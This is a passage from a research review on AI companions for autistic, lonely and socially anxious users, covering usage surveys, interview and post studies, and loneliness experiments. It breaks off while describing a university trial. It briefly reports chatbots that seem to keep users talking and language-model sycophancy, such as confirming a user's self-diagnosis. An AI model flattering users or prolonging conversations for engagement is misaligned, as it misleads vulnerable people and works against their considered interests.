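# AI companions for autistic, lonely and socially anxious users: benefits, harms and evaluation

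## Who these users are and what they seek from AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company or emotional support. A few companies build chatbots for that purpose, including Replika, which gives each customer one lasting companion, and Character.AI, which offers many invented characters. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can also become a companion without any change to the software. For example, someone might open it to fix a spreadsheet, mention a bad day, get a kind reply and come back the next evening to talk.

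Autistic, lonely and socially anxious people all use AI companions, and they may need different things from them. A companion that suits most users could be wrong for an autistic or isolated one, and the reverse could also be true. Advising a sad person to ring a friend is sensible if the person has friends but useless otherwise. Patiently explaining what a colleague's message probably meant could really help an autistic user, but it could feed the worry of a socially anxious user who keeps asking whether people are angry. Average results can hide these differences, because the average can still improve when 95 users in a hundred feel a little better after a month and five feel much worse.

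Two respondents to the survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, illustrate the range of what users seek. One, who is autistic and rarely tells people about the diagnosis, wants help in dealing with people and uses AI to "translate conversations and plan my responses". The other, who lives in isolation because of poor health, wants company from the AI itself and has come to "rely on AI to fulfill my social needs".

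### Autism, loneliness and social anxiety

Autism is a lifelong condition of brain development. Autistic people communicate and interact differently from most people, and many have intense interests, repetitive habits or unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. A diagnosis requires information about early childhood and a substantial effect on daily functioning. "Neurodivergent" is a broader term for anyone whose mind works differently from most people's, including autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

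Autistic traits are characteristics that vary across the whole population and that researchers measure by questionnaire. A high score is not a diagnosis. The Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, a large survey of mental health in England, never identifies anyone as autistic from a questionnaire alone. Toomse-Smith, Morris and colleagues explain in *Autism spectrum disorder* that participants first answer a short questionnaire about their traits, scored from 0 to 17. The survey team rules out anyone who scores 3 or less, selects 16% of those who score between 4 and 7 for a further examination, and selects everyone who scores 8 or more. In that examination, a trained interviewer rates the person during a set of conversational tasks, and only a total rating of 10 or more counts as autism. Researchers who give companion users only a questionnaire therefore learn about traits, and have to be careful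 about extending the result to autistic people.

Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. Social isolation means having few social contacts, whether or not the person minds. In the question tables for *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) asked about the two separately, asking whether people often go several days without much social interaction and whether they are satisfied with the number of close friends they have. Social anxiety is a persistent fear of being judged by others in social situations.

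Autism, loneliness and social anxiety do not always occur together. An autistic man who meets two close friends every week to play board games, and wants no more company than that, is neither lonely nor isolated. A widow can be lonely in a house full of relatives without fearing anyone's judgement. The same behaviour can also have different causes. An autistic person may leave a party because of the noise, and a socially anxious person because everybody seems to be watching. A quieter room helps the autistic guest but does little for the anxious one. A person can also be autistic, anxious and lonely at once, and then even they may find it hard to tell which of the three is the cause.

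Estimates of how many adults are autistic vary. The English survey put the share at about one in a hundred in both 2007 and 2014, and a global study estimated one in 127 people for 2021. US estimates are about twice as high. Disability Scoop's *CDC Researchers* reports an estimate from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of 2.21% of US adults, or more than five million people. The CDC's *Estimated Number of Adults Living with Autism Spectrum Disorder* breaks this down into 3.62% of men and 0.86% of women in 2017. The researchers took the rate among children, adjusted it for deaths and applied it to the census, without examining any adults. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that autism is as common among adults as among those children.

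The publishers of the 2023/4 English survey released an estimate of autism prevalence in November 2025 but withdrew it in May 2026. Toomse-Smith and colleagues had found an analysis error and, more seriously, differences between interviewers on the same examination that were too large to allow a reliable figure. In a comment for the Science Media Centre, the psychologist Rachel Moseley calls 1% a marked underestimate and considers 2% more realistic for the United Kingdom. She cites estimates of between 435,700 and 1,197,300 undiagnosed autistic people there, most of them older adults or people assigned female at birth. A fair working range is 1% to 2%. A study of AI companions that recruits only diagnosed people misses a large group. According to *Personality disorder diagnoses in UK Autistic people*, undiagnosed people probably differ from diagnosed people, for example in needing less support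 with communication and more often living independently.

### Masking and the double empathy problem

Autistic adults report disproportionately high levels of loneliness. *Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?*, a critical essay on AI companions, attributes much of this loneliness to inaccessible or unaccommodating social surroundings rather than a lack of interest in people. An older explanation was that autistic adults do not much want company or cannot manage it. Two ideas from autism research explain how social surroundings could cause loneliness.

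Masking means hiding autistic traits to fit social expectations, for example by forcing eye contact or rehearsing small talk. *I Accept Them, They Accept Me, We Enjoy Our Time Together* (Minnell, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that non-autistic people mask too, but that autistic people more often describe it as exhausting. Studies link masking to stress and in some cases to suicidal thoughts. Autistic people also mask more around non-autistic people than around each other. Someone who masks all day at work may therefore have plenty of contact but little energy left for more, and may feel that nobody there knows who they really are.

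The other is the double empathy problem, which the sociologist Damian Milton named in 2012. On this view, autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, so the difficulty comes from the pairing more than from the autistic person. If that is right, two autistic people should get on better than a mixed pair, and the studies that Minnell and colleagues summarise mostly support this. Autistic people pass information to one another more effectively than to non-autistic people. They also report better rapport with each other, and outside observers rated rapport higher in autistic pairs than in either mixed or non-autistic pairs.

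Minnell and colleagues then asked autistic adults in Australia and New Zealand about their relationships with other autistic people and analysed written answers from 142 of them. Many described mutual understanding and the relief of not having to mask. Others described clashes, or too little energy to keep a friendship going, and the team concluded that a shared diagnosis does not guarantee compatibility. The researchers recruited largely through autism groups on social media, which probably favours people who already like autistic company, and 60% of the participants had a university degree. (They also had to throw out 676 fake responses, more than four for every genuine one, which is a warning for anyone who studies this population through online surveys with prizes.)

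The two ideas suggest both a benefit and a limit for AI companions. A chatbot demands no eye contact, and a user can be blunt with it or talk about tram timetables for two hours without social consequences, which could be a relief. But using one doesn't make the office, the school or the family any more accessible. The essay on chatbot companions also argues that the products often rest on conventional assumptions about what communication and friendship should look like. If so, an autistic user could face the double empathy problem again with the chatbot. The essay accepts companions only as temporary support, but its argument is about design and it doesn't measure what happens to users.

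### How many people use AI this way

Published estimates of AI companion use range from 4% to 35% of adults, but the surveys differed in whom they sampled and what they measured. The lowest estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) and the highest from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center's estimate falls between them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* provide figures for Britain.

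| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The same adults | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | 4,031 US adults who use the internet | Any of seven purposes in the past six months, amusement included | 27% |
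| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Ever having used an "AI companion app" | 35% |
| AISI | 2,028 UK participants | Using AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who regularly use language models | Using them for personal and emotional support | 31% |

Elon's 27% is higher than Pew's figures mostly because Elon used a broader definition. It counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplay, and romantic chat. Amusement was by far the most common, at 66% of those who qualified, while 38% had sought personal advice and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Multiplying those shares by 27% gives about 10% of online adults for personal advice and 5% for loneliness, very close to Pew's 10% and 4%.

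Frequent use is much less common. AISI's figure falls from 33% to 8% if we count only people who use AI for emotional purposes every week, and to 4% if we count only daily users. Only 8% of Verasight's respondents call themselves frequent users of companion apps. Verasight's 35% seems high given Pew's finding that 3% of adults use Character.AI, probably because many respondents thought of ChatGPT when they read "companion app".

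Sampling also adds some error to these estimates. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports another Elon poll from the same month, in which 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, whereas Pew found in February that only 49% ever use a chatbot. A few months of growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Taken together, these surveys seem to suggest that between 4% and 10% of adults use a chatbot for company or emotional support, and not just for entertainment.

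Younger adults are far more likely to use AI for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 say they use AI this way, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. Most of this use happens on general assistants. Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, while 1% used Character.AI more than any other chatbot. Rules or tests that cover only products sold as companions would miss most of the use.

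How these users describe their relationship with AI depends a good deal on how the question is asked. When offered three descriptions, 45% chose "just a tool", 38% chose a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17% chose something like a friend or confidant. When asked directly whether they consider AI a friend, 31% of the same people said yes. Among the less sociable respondents, 29% had used AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable, and fewer saw it as only a tool.

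These surveys contain almost no information about autistic users. None of Rainie and Husser's eighty questions concerns autism, and adding one would not have helped much. About 200 of Pew's 5,119 respondents use chatbots for companionship. If autistic people made up 1–2% of those users, as they do of the general population, Pew's sample would include two to four of them. Autistic people may well be more common among companion users, but a general survey of this size could not establish that.

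### Considered interests, compensation and displacement

We can judge whether a companion is good for someone by whether it is aligned with that person's considered interests, meaning what they would endorse after reflection and with the relevant facts. For companions, this sense of "alignment" is more useful than the broader one usual in AI research, which is that a system does what people want it to do.

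A company may profit from long conversations whether or not they do the user any good, and 27% of Elon's companion users said that their chatbot at times seemed to want to keep them talking. What users ask for in the moment can also differ from what they would want on reflection. One respondent with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hides them from a therapist for fear of being forced into hospital. A chatbot that only listens gives this person what they asked for but may still fail them badly.

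The standard doesn't let outsiders decide either. Minnell and colleagues point out that researchers have often interpreted autistic people's preference for online contact, or for friendships built around a shared interest, as keeping others at a distance, when it can be real closeness for them. An autistic user who has thought about it and likes spending Sunday evening with a chatbot is not worse off for doing so. Time spent with other people is a poor measure of success if the user never wanted it.

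The compensation and displacement hypotheses are rival predictions about how AI companions affect people who have too little company. According to the compensation hypothesis, the companion supplies something missing, such as a listener at three in the morning or a place to rehearse a hard conversation. The people with the least company should then gain the most, and their contact with others should hold steady or grow as they become more confident. According to the displacement hypothesis, time with the companion replaces time with people. Because the companion is easier than a friend, the user calls the friend less, the friendship fades, and the user needs the companion more.

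Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 39% of Americans thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the opposite. People's accounts of their own experience are more positive. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) found that 10% say chatbots eased their loneliness and 5% say chatbots made it worse.

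A single survey cannot show which hypothesis is correct. Displacement and compensation both predict that heavy users will be lonelier than light users, the latter because lonely people have the most reason to seek out a companion. The higher use among Elon's less sociable respondents is consistent with either hypothesis. To distinguish between them, researchers have to assign companions to people at random or follow the same people long enough to see whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. Both hypotheses could also be true, either of different people or of the same person at different times, such as the first week and the sixth month.

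## What autistic users say in interviews and online posts

Interviews and online posts can show what autistic users get from conversations with AI companions and how those conversations go wrong, but they cannot settle whether the companions make up for missing company or replace the company people already have. Most of this research concerns ChatGPT, and some of it groups autistic people with people who have ADHD or other conditions.

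### From Kuki to lasting relationships

In *Can I be More Social with a Chatbot?*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2024) asked six autistic and six non-autistic adults to chat with Kuki, a chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old woman from Leeds, for between one and four weeks. Kuki is an older type of chatbot that matches a user's words to a reply using rules its programmers wrote, whereas ChatGPT composes new text each time. The researchers recruited participants through autism self-advocacy groups, colleges, Facebook and Reddit, and relied on self-reported diagnoses. None of the participants had used a chatbot before. They chatted for about 13 minutes a day about whatever they liked, and the researchers then interviewed them, read the chat logs and gave them three questionnaires.

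Some autistic participants liked that nothing they said could upset Kuki. One vented to it about everyday frustrations because you "cannot make Kuki mad", and three of the six felt comfortable opening up. Others had bad experiences. One mentioned an aunt's death and got nothing that felt like sympathy. Another explained that a disability made some things hard to understand, and Kuki answered, "Maybe if you practiced more, it would be easier for you." Kuki also forgot earlier conversations. Two autistic participants stopped chatting, and the team saw no sign of a relationship developing.

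The results on trust are inconsistent. In their abstract, the researchers write that the autistic participants trusted Kuki more and so expected deeper conversation. On the trust questionnaire, however, the autistic participants scored lower than the others, and they also rated the whole experience worse. With six people in each group, one or two unhappy participants could account for either difference. The interviews suggest how both statements could be partly true. The non-autistic participants mostly tested what the software could do, and any hint of sympathy pleasantly surprised them. The autistic participants more often treated Kuki as someone to confide in, and were more disappointed when it failed them. (One wondered whether to alert the authorities when Kuki seemed to describe being molested, before remembering that it was a program.)

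Language models have since removed several of these obstacles. They can respond to what a user wrote, express sympathy appropriately, and remember details between conversations. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people with close and mostly romantic attachments to general assistants such as ChatGPT. They analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people from online companion communities and interviewed 13, some of whom they found through TikTok accounts about AI companions. The interviewees' relationships had lasted ten months on average. None of the interviewees had set out to start one, and several had begun by asking for help with job applications or creative writing.

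Eight of the 13 interviewees volunteered that they had ADHD or were autistic, and many called this a key reason why their relationship with the AI fulfilled them. Five valued having somewhere free of judgement, and six said the AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not. These relationships also depend on a company's decisions. After OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, the mood on the Reddit forum began to decline, and interviewees described trying to restore their companions from saved records or move them to another company's model.

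The figure of eight in 13 does not establish that most people with AI partners are neurodivergent, because the sample is tiny and came from communities of enthusiasts. The count also does not separate autism from ADHD. The contrast with Kuki is partly due to recruitment. Xygkou and colleagues gave a chatbot to people who had never used one, while Lee and colleagues recruited people who already had a relationship with one. Better technology probably explains part of the difference, but recruitment alone would have produced much of it.

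### Four ways autistic people use ChatGPT

Most autistic people who write about ChatGPT online describe uses more ordinary than romance. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They found 6,013 posts, and 3,984 remained after a small language model filtered out those that were off topic or not about the writer's own experience. Two researchers checked 162 posts by hand and agreed almost perfectly on which ones concerned ChatGPT and autism. The researchers could not verify that the writers were autistic or that they had written the posts without AI.

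The lead author then labelled excerpts by theme, and found 239 about uses and 50 about risks. The paper's percentages are shares of these labels. For example, translation between autistic and non-autistic communication accounts for 36% of the labels about uses, which does not mean that 36% of autistic users translate with ChatGPT. The counts also don't show that benefits outnumber harms by almost five to one, since someone who had a bad experience may have left without posting.

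Translation was the largest theme, with 86 excerpts. Some users paste in an ambiguous message and ask whether it contains sarcasm or a hidden complaint. Others paste in their own blunt draft and ask for a more diplomatic one. One user wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had got only a vague "later" while customers were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note explaining that the user's part of the system worked and asking the colleague to take the lead. Some users also use ChatGPT to communicate when they cannot speak.

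A further 58 excerpts were about getting started on tasks. Many autistic people have trouble beginning, planning and organising tasks even when they want to do them, a difficulty psychologists call executive dysfunction. Users describe typing out everything on their minds in no particular order and asking ChatGPT to sort it into steps. Another 45 were about calming distress, sometimes during a crisis. One person at a swimming pool typed "overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that it helped.

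The remaining 50 were about making sense of one's identity. Some users asked ChatGPT to go through the diagnostic criteria for autism, and one says they found out they were autistic this way, a year before a professional diagnosed them. Others found words for experiences they had never been able to explain, or recognised themselves in the model's literal and orderly style.

This last use is risky because language models tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A person who suspects they are autistic and asks ChatGPT to confirm it may be told yes whether or not they are. Another user showed the problem when they got ChatGPT to agree that it was itself "autism-adjacent". Ma and colleagues list 18 excerpts under the reinforcement of delusional thinking, including paranoia and obsessive medical research. The label seems too strong for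 the posts they quote, which are mostly warnings against self-diagnosis with ChatGPT and include no first-hand account of a delusion. Translation has a related weakness. One user asks ChatGPT to distinguish manipulation from reality in difficult exchanges, but it has only the messages the user pastes in and one side of the story.

### Support for negative self-talk

People who post about ChatGPT usually have strong feelings about it. To reach a wider group, *Reimagining Support* (Carik, Izaac and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 200 autistic adults through SPARK, a large American platform that connects researchers with autistic people. Respondents had to have experienced negative self-talk, such as telling themselves that they are worthless or that everyone hates them, but did not need to have used AI. More than 60% wanted to share such thoughts with someone, and 80% said they had no one to talk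 to.

Only 17% of the respondents, or 34 people, used AI for mental health support, and about three quarters of those found it useful. Respondents as a whole rated AI the least helpful listener for discussing their worst recurring thought. It averaged 2.13 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 for a therapist, 2.79 for a friend or partner and 2.29 for family. Since most respondents had never used AI this way, many of the ratings must reflect expectations. AI still scored close to family, but most respondents had no one to talk to, so the small gap may reflect a lack of family support as much as the helpfulness of AI.

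Respondents disagreed about what tone a chatbot should take. A factual tone scored highest on average, slightly ahead of a friendly one. One person wrote that a machine "should sound like a machine", while others wanted warmth. Respondents worried most that AI would misread their thoughts or fail to understand how they think. They worried least about becoming too reliant on it, although one described spending whole days on videos and chatbots and no longer caring about health or responsibilities.

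The survey team also asked respondents how they would open a conversation with a chatbot about these thoughts. They sent some of these openings to ChatGPT and Claude and showed the replies to three practitioners who work with autistic people: an occupational therapist, a cognitive behavioural therapy specialist and a community support specialist. All three found the replies vague and wordy. One model answered someone who saw no way out of their problems by saying that small steps forward are possible even in the darkest moments. The practitioners thought many of their clients would need something much more concrete. They also worried that "I am struggling and need help" could mean a stressful day or a suicidal crisis, and that the models offered support without finding out which.

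The autistic respondents never rated these replies, and they might have disagreed with the practitioners about lists. Respondents scored a list of suggestions above every other format, while the practitioners criticised the models for offering long lists that could overwhelm a distressed client. Perhaps the two groups had different lists in mind, or the practitioners' clients need more support than people who complete a 40-minute online survey. The models have also changed a great deal since Carik and colleagues ran this test, so it could turn out differently on a current model.

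### Why a chatbot can be easier to talk to

Suppose an autistic woman's manager writes to her on Friday afternoon, "Let's catch up about the report on Monday." She can't tell whether she is in trouble, so she thinks of calling a colleague to ask. On the phone she would have to follow speech over background noise, answer within a second or two, keep her voice friendly and work out from the colleague's tone whether the question was annoying. If she was still unsure, she would have to decide whether asking again was too much. At the end of a working week she may well decide not to call, and worry until Monday.

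Typing the question to a chatbot removes most of this work. Text has no background noise or tone of voice, and the user can reply when ready and read the answer twice. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, Elías López, an autistic data analyst, says he prefers messaging because he cannot tolerate the noise of a phone call. Respondents to the survey on negative self-talk also preferred text to speech (3.32 versus 2.80 out of five).

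The replies are also predictable, at least in form. An answer nearly always comes within seconds and is almost never irritable, so the user does not have to prepare for several possible reactions. This could matter a lot to someone who finds uncertainty stressful. Carik and colleagues listed 19 anxious or negative thoughts, and the one their respondents had most often was "I need to be prepared before things happen". *From chat to change*, a review of conversational technology for autistic people, identifies predictable interaction as a common feature of these systems, along with reduced social pressure and the chance to practise repeatedly.

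She can also ask a chatbot what the manager meant five times in five different ways without trying anyone's patience. Ma and colleagues quote one user who says that talking to AI is the only time they aren't afraid of annoying someone with too many questions. Finally, she doesn't need to mask. Another user found it refreshing that AI "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly", and some of the autistic participants in the Kuki study stopped hiding their traits once they felt at ease with it. She can put the effort she would have spent monitoring her tone into understanding the message.

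An AI companion may give a user a conversation that would otherwise not have happened, and sometimes that conversation leads to others. López used his companions on the app Paradot as "a training ground where I can feel safe" and rehearsed telling people that he is autistic. When he did tell people, they reacted much better than he had feared. This is how compensation is supposed to work, but it is only one man's account.

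Part of the appeal isn't specific to autistic users. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), companion users in general said they could say anything without the usual social consequences. A 21-year-old woman in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of ChatGPT users, wanted to vent "without burdening someone". Relief from masking and from noise seems more particular to autistic users, but only one of the studies of neurodivergent users covered here, the one on Kuki, included a non-autistic comparison group.

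The gain also has limits. An empty text box can be a barrier, and one survey respondent asked how they were supposed to start a conversation with a robot when they had no idea how to start one with a person. An update can change a familiar companion overnight. A companion that is patient but never disagrees is poor practice for real conversations, and López himself complains that his companions "say 'yes' to everything". Telling the chatbot about one's autism does not reliably help either. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* reports that it can leave users torn between feeling supported and feeling infantilised.

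### When translation becomes masking

The same woman might next ask the chatbot to write her reply to the manager. In her own draft, she wrote, "Is there a problem with the report?" In the chatbot's version, she thanks the manager, says she looks forward to Monday and asks whether she should prepare anything. The reply is well received, and so is another message she has the chatbot check the following week. She never sends her own version, so she never finds out whether it would have been fine. After a few months she may believe that her own words are not good enough for anybody.

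One user in Ma and colleagues' collection found ChatGPT so helpful that they relied on it more and more, until they could not send an email without it. They came to feel that it was "literally just computer algorithms interacting with people through me" and called the result "the ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues call this automated masking and placed 16 excerpts in this category. A chatbot that lets someone stop masking in private conversation can therefore also do their masking for them when they communicate with other people.

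*Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (Giri, Brady and Marathe, 2026) reports on 50-minute video interviews with 23 neurodivergent adults, recruited through university mailing lists in the American Midwest and neurodivergence forums on Reddit. Most had ADHD or were autistic, others had conditions such as social anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and many had more than one condition. Twelve described AI as a tool for masking, because it produces text that sounds like the writing of someone who is not neurodivergent. One pointed out that this doesn't work well if the text sounds robotic, because autistic people are already stereotyped that way.

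Automated masking takes much less effort than ordinary masking, but users still feel that colleagues know only the performance. It also doesn't solve the double empathy problem. If a chatbot rewrites only the autistic person's messages, that person does all the adapting, and their manager never learns that their blunt questions are meant only as questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could instead keep the blunt wording and add a note explaining it.

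Translation can still suit some people. Many don't care whether an email to the IT department expresses their personality, and an autistic employee who would rather save the energy for friends in the evening may be making a very sensible choice. The user who spoke of the ultimate masking had lost that choice. A fair test of whether the help still serves someone's considered interests is whether they could send the message without it and sometimes do. The setting also matters, because a friend who has only read the chatbot's versions of someone's messages hasn't got to know the person who sent them.

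Eight of Giri and colleagues' 23 interviewees used AI in place of human interaction, some because they did not want to burden their friends. This is considerate, but it may also be how AI begins to displace human contact, because friends who don't hear about someone's bad days have fewer reasons to call and little chance to say that they don't mind listening. The interviewees also knew that confiding in a chatbot put their privacy at risk, but ignored the risk when they were upset, with one saying, "I just disregard it".

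### What these accounts can show and whom they leave out

Accounts like these are good evidence of how chatbots affect people and what using them means to those people. They show that a chatbot can spare someone the effort of masking, that polished emails can undermine a person's confidence in their own, and that "not burdening people" is a reason autistic users themselves give for using one. A questionnaire about hours of use would not have captured this. The accounts also make both compensation and displacement plausible. Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said their companion had made them more sociable or better able to support the people around them, while one of Carik and colleagues' respondents feared that talking to AI could become "addictive and further fuel isolation".

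Nearly every study recruited people who already used chatbots and were willing to discuss it, so we don't know how common any of this is. Carik and colleagues did include non-users. Compared with people who already used AI for mental health support, non-users had about a tenth of the odds of giving a higher rating to the idea of AI as someone to talk to. They were also more worried that it would not understand their emotions.

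Such accounts also cannot establish cause. The user who could no longer write emails alone blames ChatGPT and may be right, but a new job or burnout could have made emails harder at the same time. People who say that a companion made them more sociable might have become more sociable anyway.

Autistic people with an intellectual disability are almost entirely absent from these studies. Carik and colleagues required respondents to read and write English comfortably and to give consent independently. The Kuki study had one participant with a learning disability, who was among the most frustrated with the chatbot. Collections of posts exclude people who do not write, including many who do not speak, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the people whose posts they studied were probably fluent and comfortable with technology. An accessible way to talk may matter most to the people left out,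 but a text-based chatbot may be of no use to them.

Few of these accounts come from people who quit. Some appear among the 16 excerpts that Ma and colleagues group under conflict with an autistic sense of justice. Some writers object that AI damages the environment, copies artists' work and takes their jobs. One gave it up for such reasons, while accepting that it can make life easier for autistic people. Non-autistic people raise the same objections, so it is unclear how much they have to do with autism. Far fewer accounts come from people who quit because a chatbot bored, confused or hurt them. Giri and colleagues did not interview any non-users, and Lee and colleagues surveyed only people whose relationship with a chatbot had lasted at least two months, which excluded anyone who quit sooner.

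## Experiments with lonely and socially anxious users

People who choose to talk to a chatbot may already differ from those who don't. *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction* (Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues, 2026) let 19 psychology students choose between talking to ChatGPT and talking to a psychologist. Those who chose ChatGPT were much lonelier at the start, averaging 6.69 on a loneliness scale against 3.66 for the others. Anyone who measured loneliness only at the end could have wrongly attributed this existing difference to ChatGPT.

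Random assignment removes this problem. If chance decides who talks to the chatbot, both groups should contain about the same share of shy people, recently divorced people and people who are about to make a new friend, even if nobody measured these things. The comparison group also shows what would have happened anyway, for example as new students settle in. But the groups stop being alike if more people drop out of one than the other, and following an instruction to use a chatbot is different from wanting to use one.

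Several of these trials report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If loneliness falls by a d of 0.25, someone who began in the middle of the group ends up less lonely than about 60% of the group was at the start.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

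The best-known evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a set of studies later published in the Journal of Consumer Research. For one experiment in April 2023, the researchers recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a talkative companion built on the language model GPT-3. Others chatted with Jessie posing as a human, chatted with another participant, used YouTube or did nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

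| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| AI companion posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points whether people talked to the companion or to another person. It fell less among those who watched YouTube videos, and that fall could be due to chance. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion worked as well as a person and better than videos, but the groups were too small to establish either claim firmly. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics puts the margin of error for the difference between companion and person at nearly seven points either way, as large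 as the benefit. Loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the companion than with YouTube, with a margin of error of almost five points.

The experiment also wasn't strictly randomised. Anyone who waited more than a minute for a human partner got the disguised chatbot instead, and the team analysed only the 37% of that group who believed the disguise. The team excluded 305 people for failing comprehension checks, mostly because they misread one question, but the results held when it included them. The human partners were strangers doing a paid task, so the experiment doesn't compare an AI companion with a friend.

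Participants felt less lonely after talking to the companion than they had predicted. In Carik and colleagues' survey, autistic adults who had never used AI for support rated it a poor listener. Some of them might like it more than they expect, though the experiment did not test this.

### Why feeling heard matters

Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues helps to explain the relief. In May 2024, 1,381 people talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first was the caring companion. The second was a formal assistant that would discuss any topic but offered no emotional response. The third would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

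Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion (d = 0.30) and by 2.1 points with the formal assistant (d = 0.07), while the limited chatbot made no difference. Participants also rated how heard they felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Participants also rated the companion as more competent, but in a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as competence did.

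This makes it unlikely that just any 15 minutes of typing would have had the same effect. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard was the cause, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots but could not control whether they felt heard. The companion also had a human name and a different style of conversation, and people whose mood had improved for some other reason may have rated the companion more generously.

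Asking people about loneliness beforehand might have made them expect to improve. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 713 people and asked about loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 with the companion and 36.9 with the limited chatbot (d = 0.40), so the first questionnaire doesn't explain the result.

People may differ in what makes them feel heard. A warm reply worked best on average in this sample, but many autistic adults in Carik and colleagues' survey preferred a factual tone. For someone who finds effusive sympathy fake or tiring, a plain answer to their question might better show that the chatbot had taken in what they wrote.

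### Relief that doesn't build up

A person can feel better just after closing a companion app without becoming a less lonely person. A lasting reduction in loneliness would still be there the next afternoon, and perhaps a month after the person stopped using the app.

De Freitas and colleagues came closer to testing lasting change in a week-long study in April 2024. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to an improved Jessie, which could remember earlier conversations. A control group only reported its loneliness once a day. The analysis covered the 314 companion users and 362 controls who completed all seven days. Companion users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20), with a drop on every day of the week. After their conversations, they were less lonely than the control group on all seven days, but the difference was statistically significant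 on four.

But the relief did not build up. The control group averaged 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth, which suggests that companion users were about as lonely as everyone else by the start of their next conversation. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, by an estimated 0.9 points a day with the companion and 1.4 points without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily questions themselves as a form of care. De Freitas (2026) later described the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief" in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

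The drift in the control group is also a reason for caution about programmes without a comparison group. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Some of that decline might have happened if someone had simply asked them every week how they were.

Temporary relief can still be worth having. Someone who is awake and miserable at three in the morning may only need help getting through the night. But a companion whose effects wear off gives its user a reason to return every day, so it is important to find out how daily use affects the rest of the person's life.

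Lonelier people may get more relief from AI companions. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research by De Freitas and colleagues, lists this among the main findings. If true, it supports the compensation hypothesis. But the pattern could also arise because people who are having a very bad day when a study begins usually feel better later whatever they do, and because someone who starts with a loneliness score of 80 out of 100 has more room to improve than someone who starts at 15. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare very lonely companion users with equally lonely people in the control group. The average participant in these experiments scored in the thirties, so most of the evidence concerns people who were only mildly lonely.

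### A chatbot or a fellow student

The companion did much worse in a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC). According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. The start of university suits such a trial because many students have left old friends behind and have not yet made new ones.

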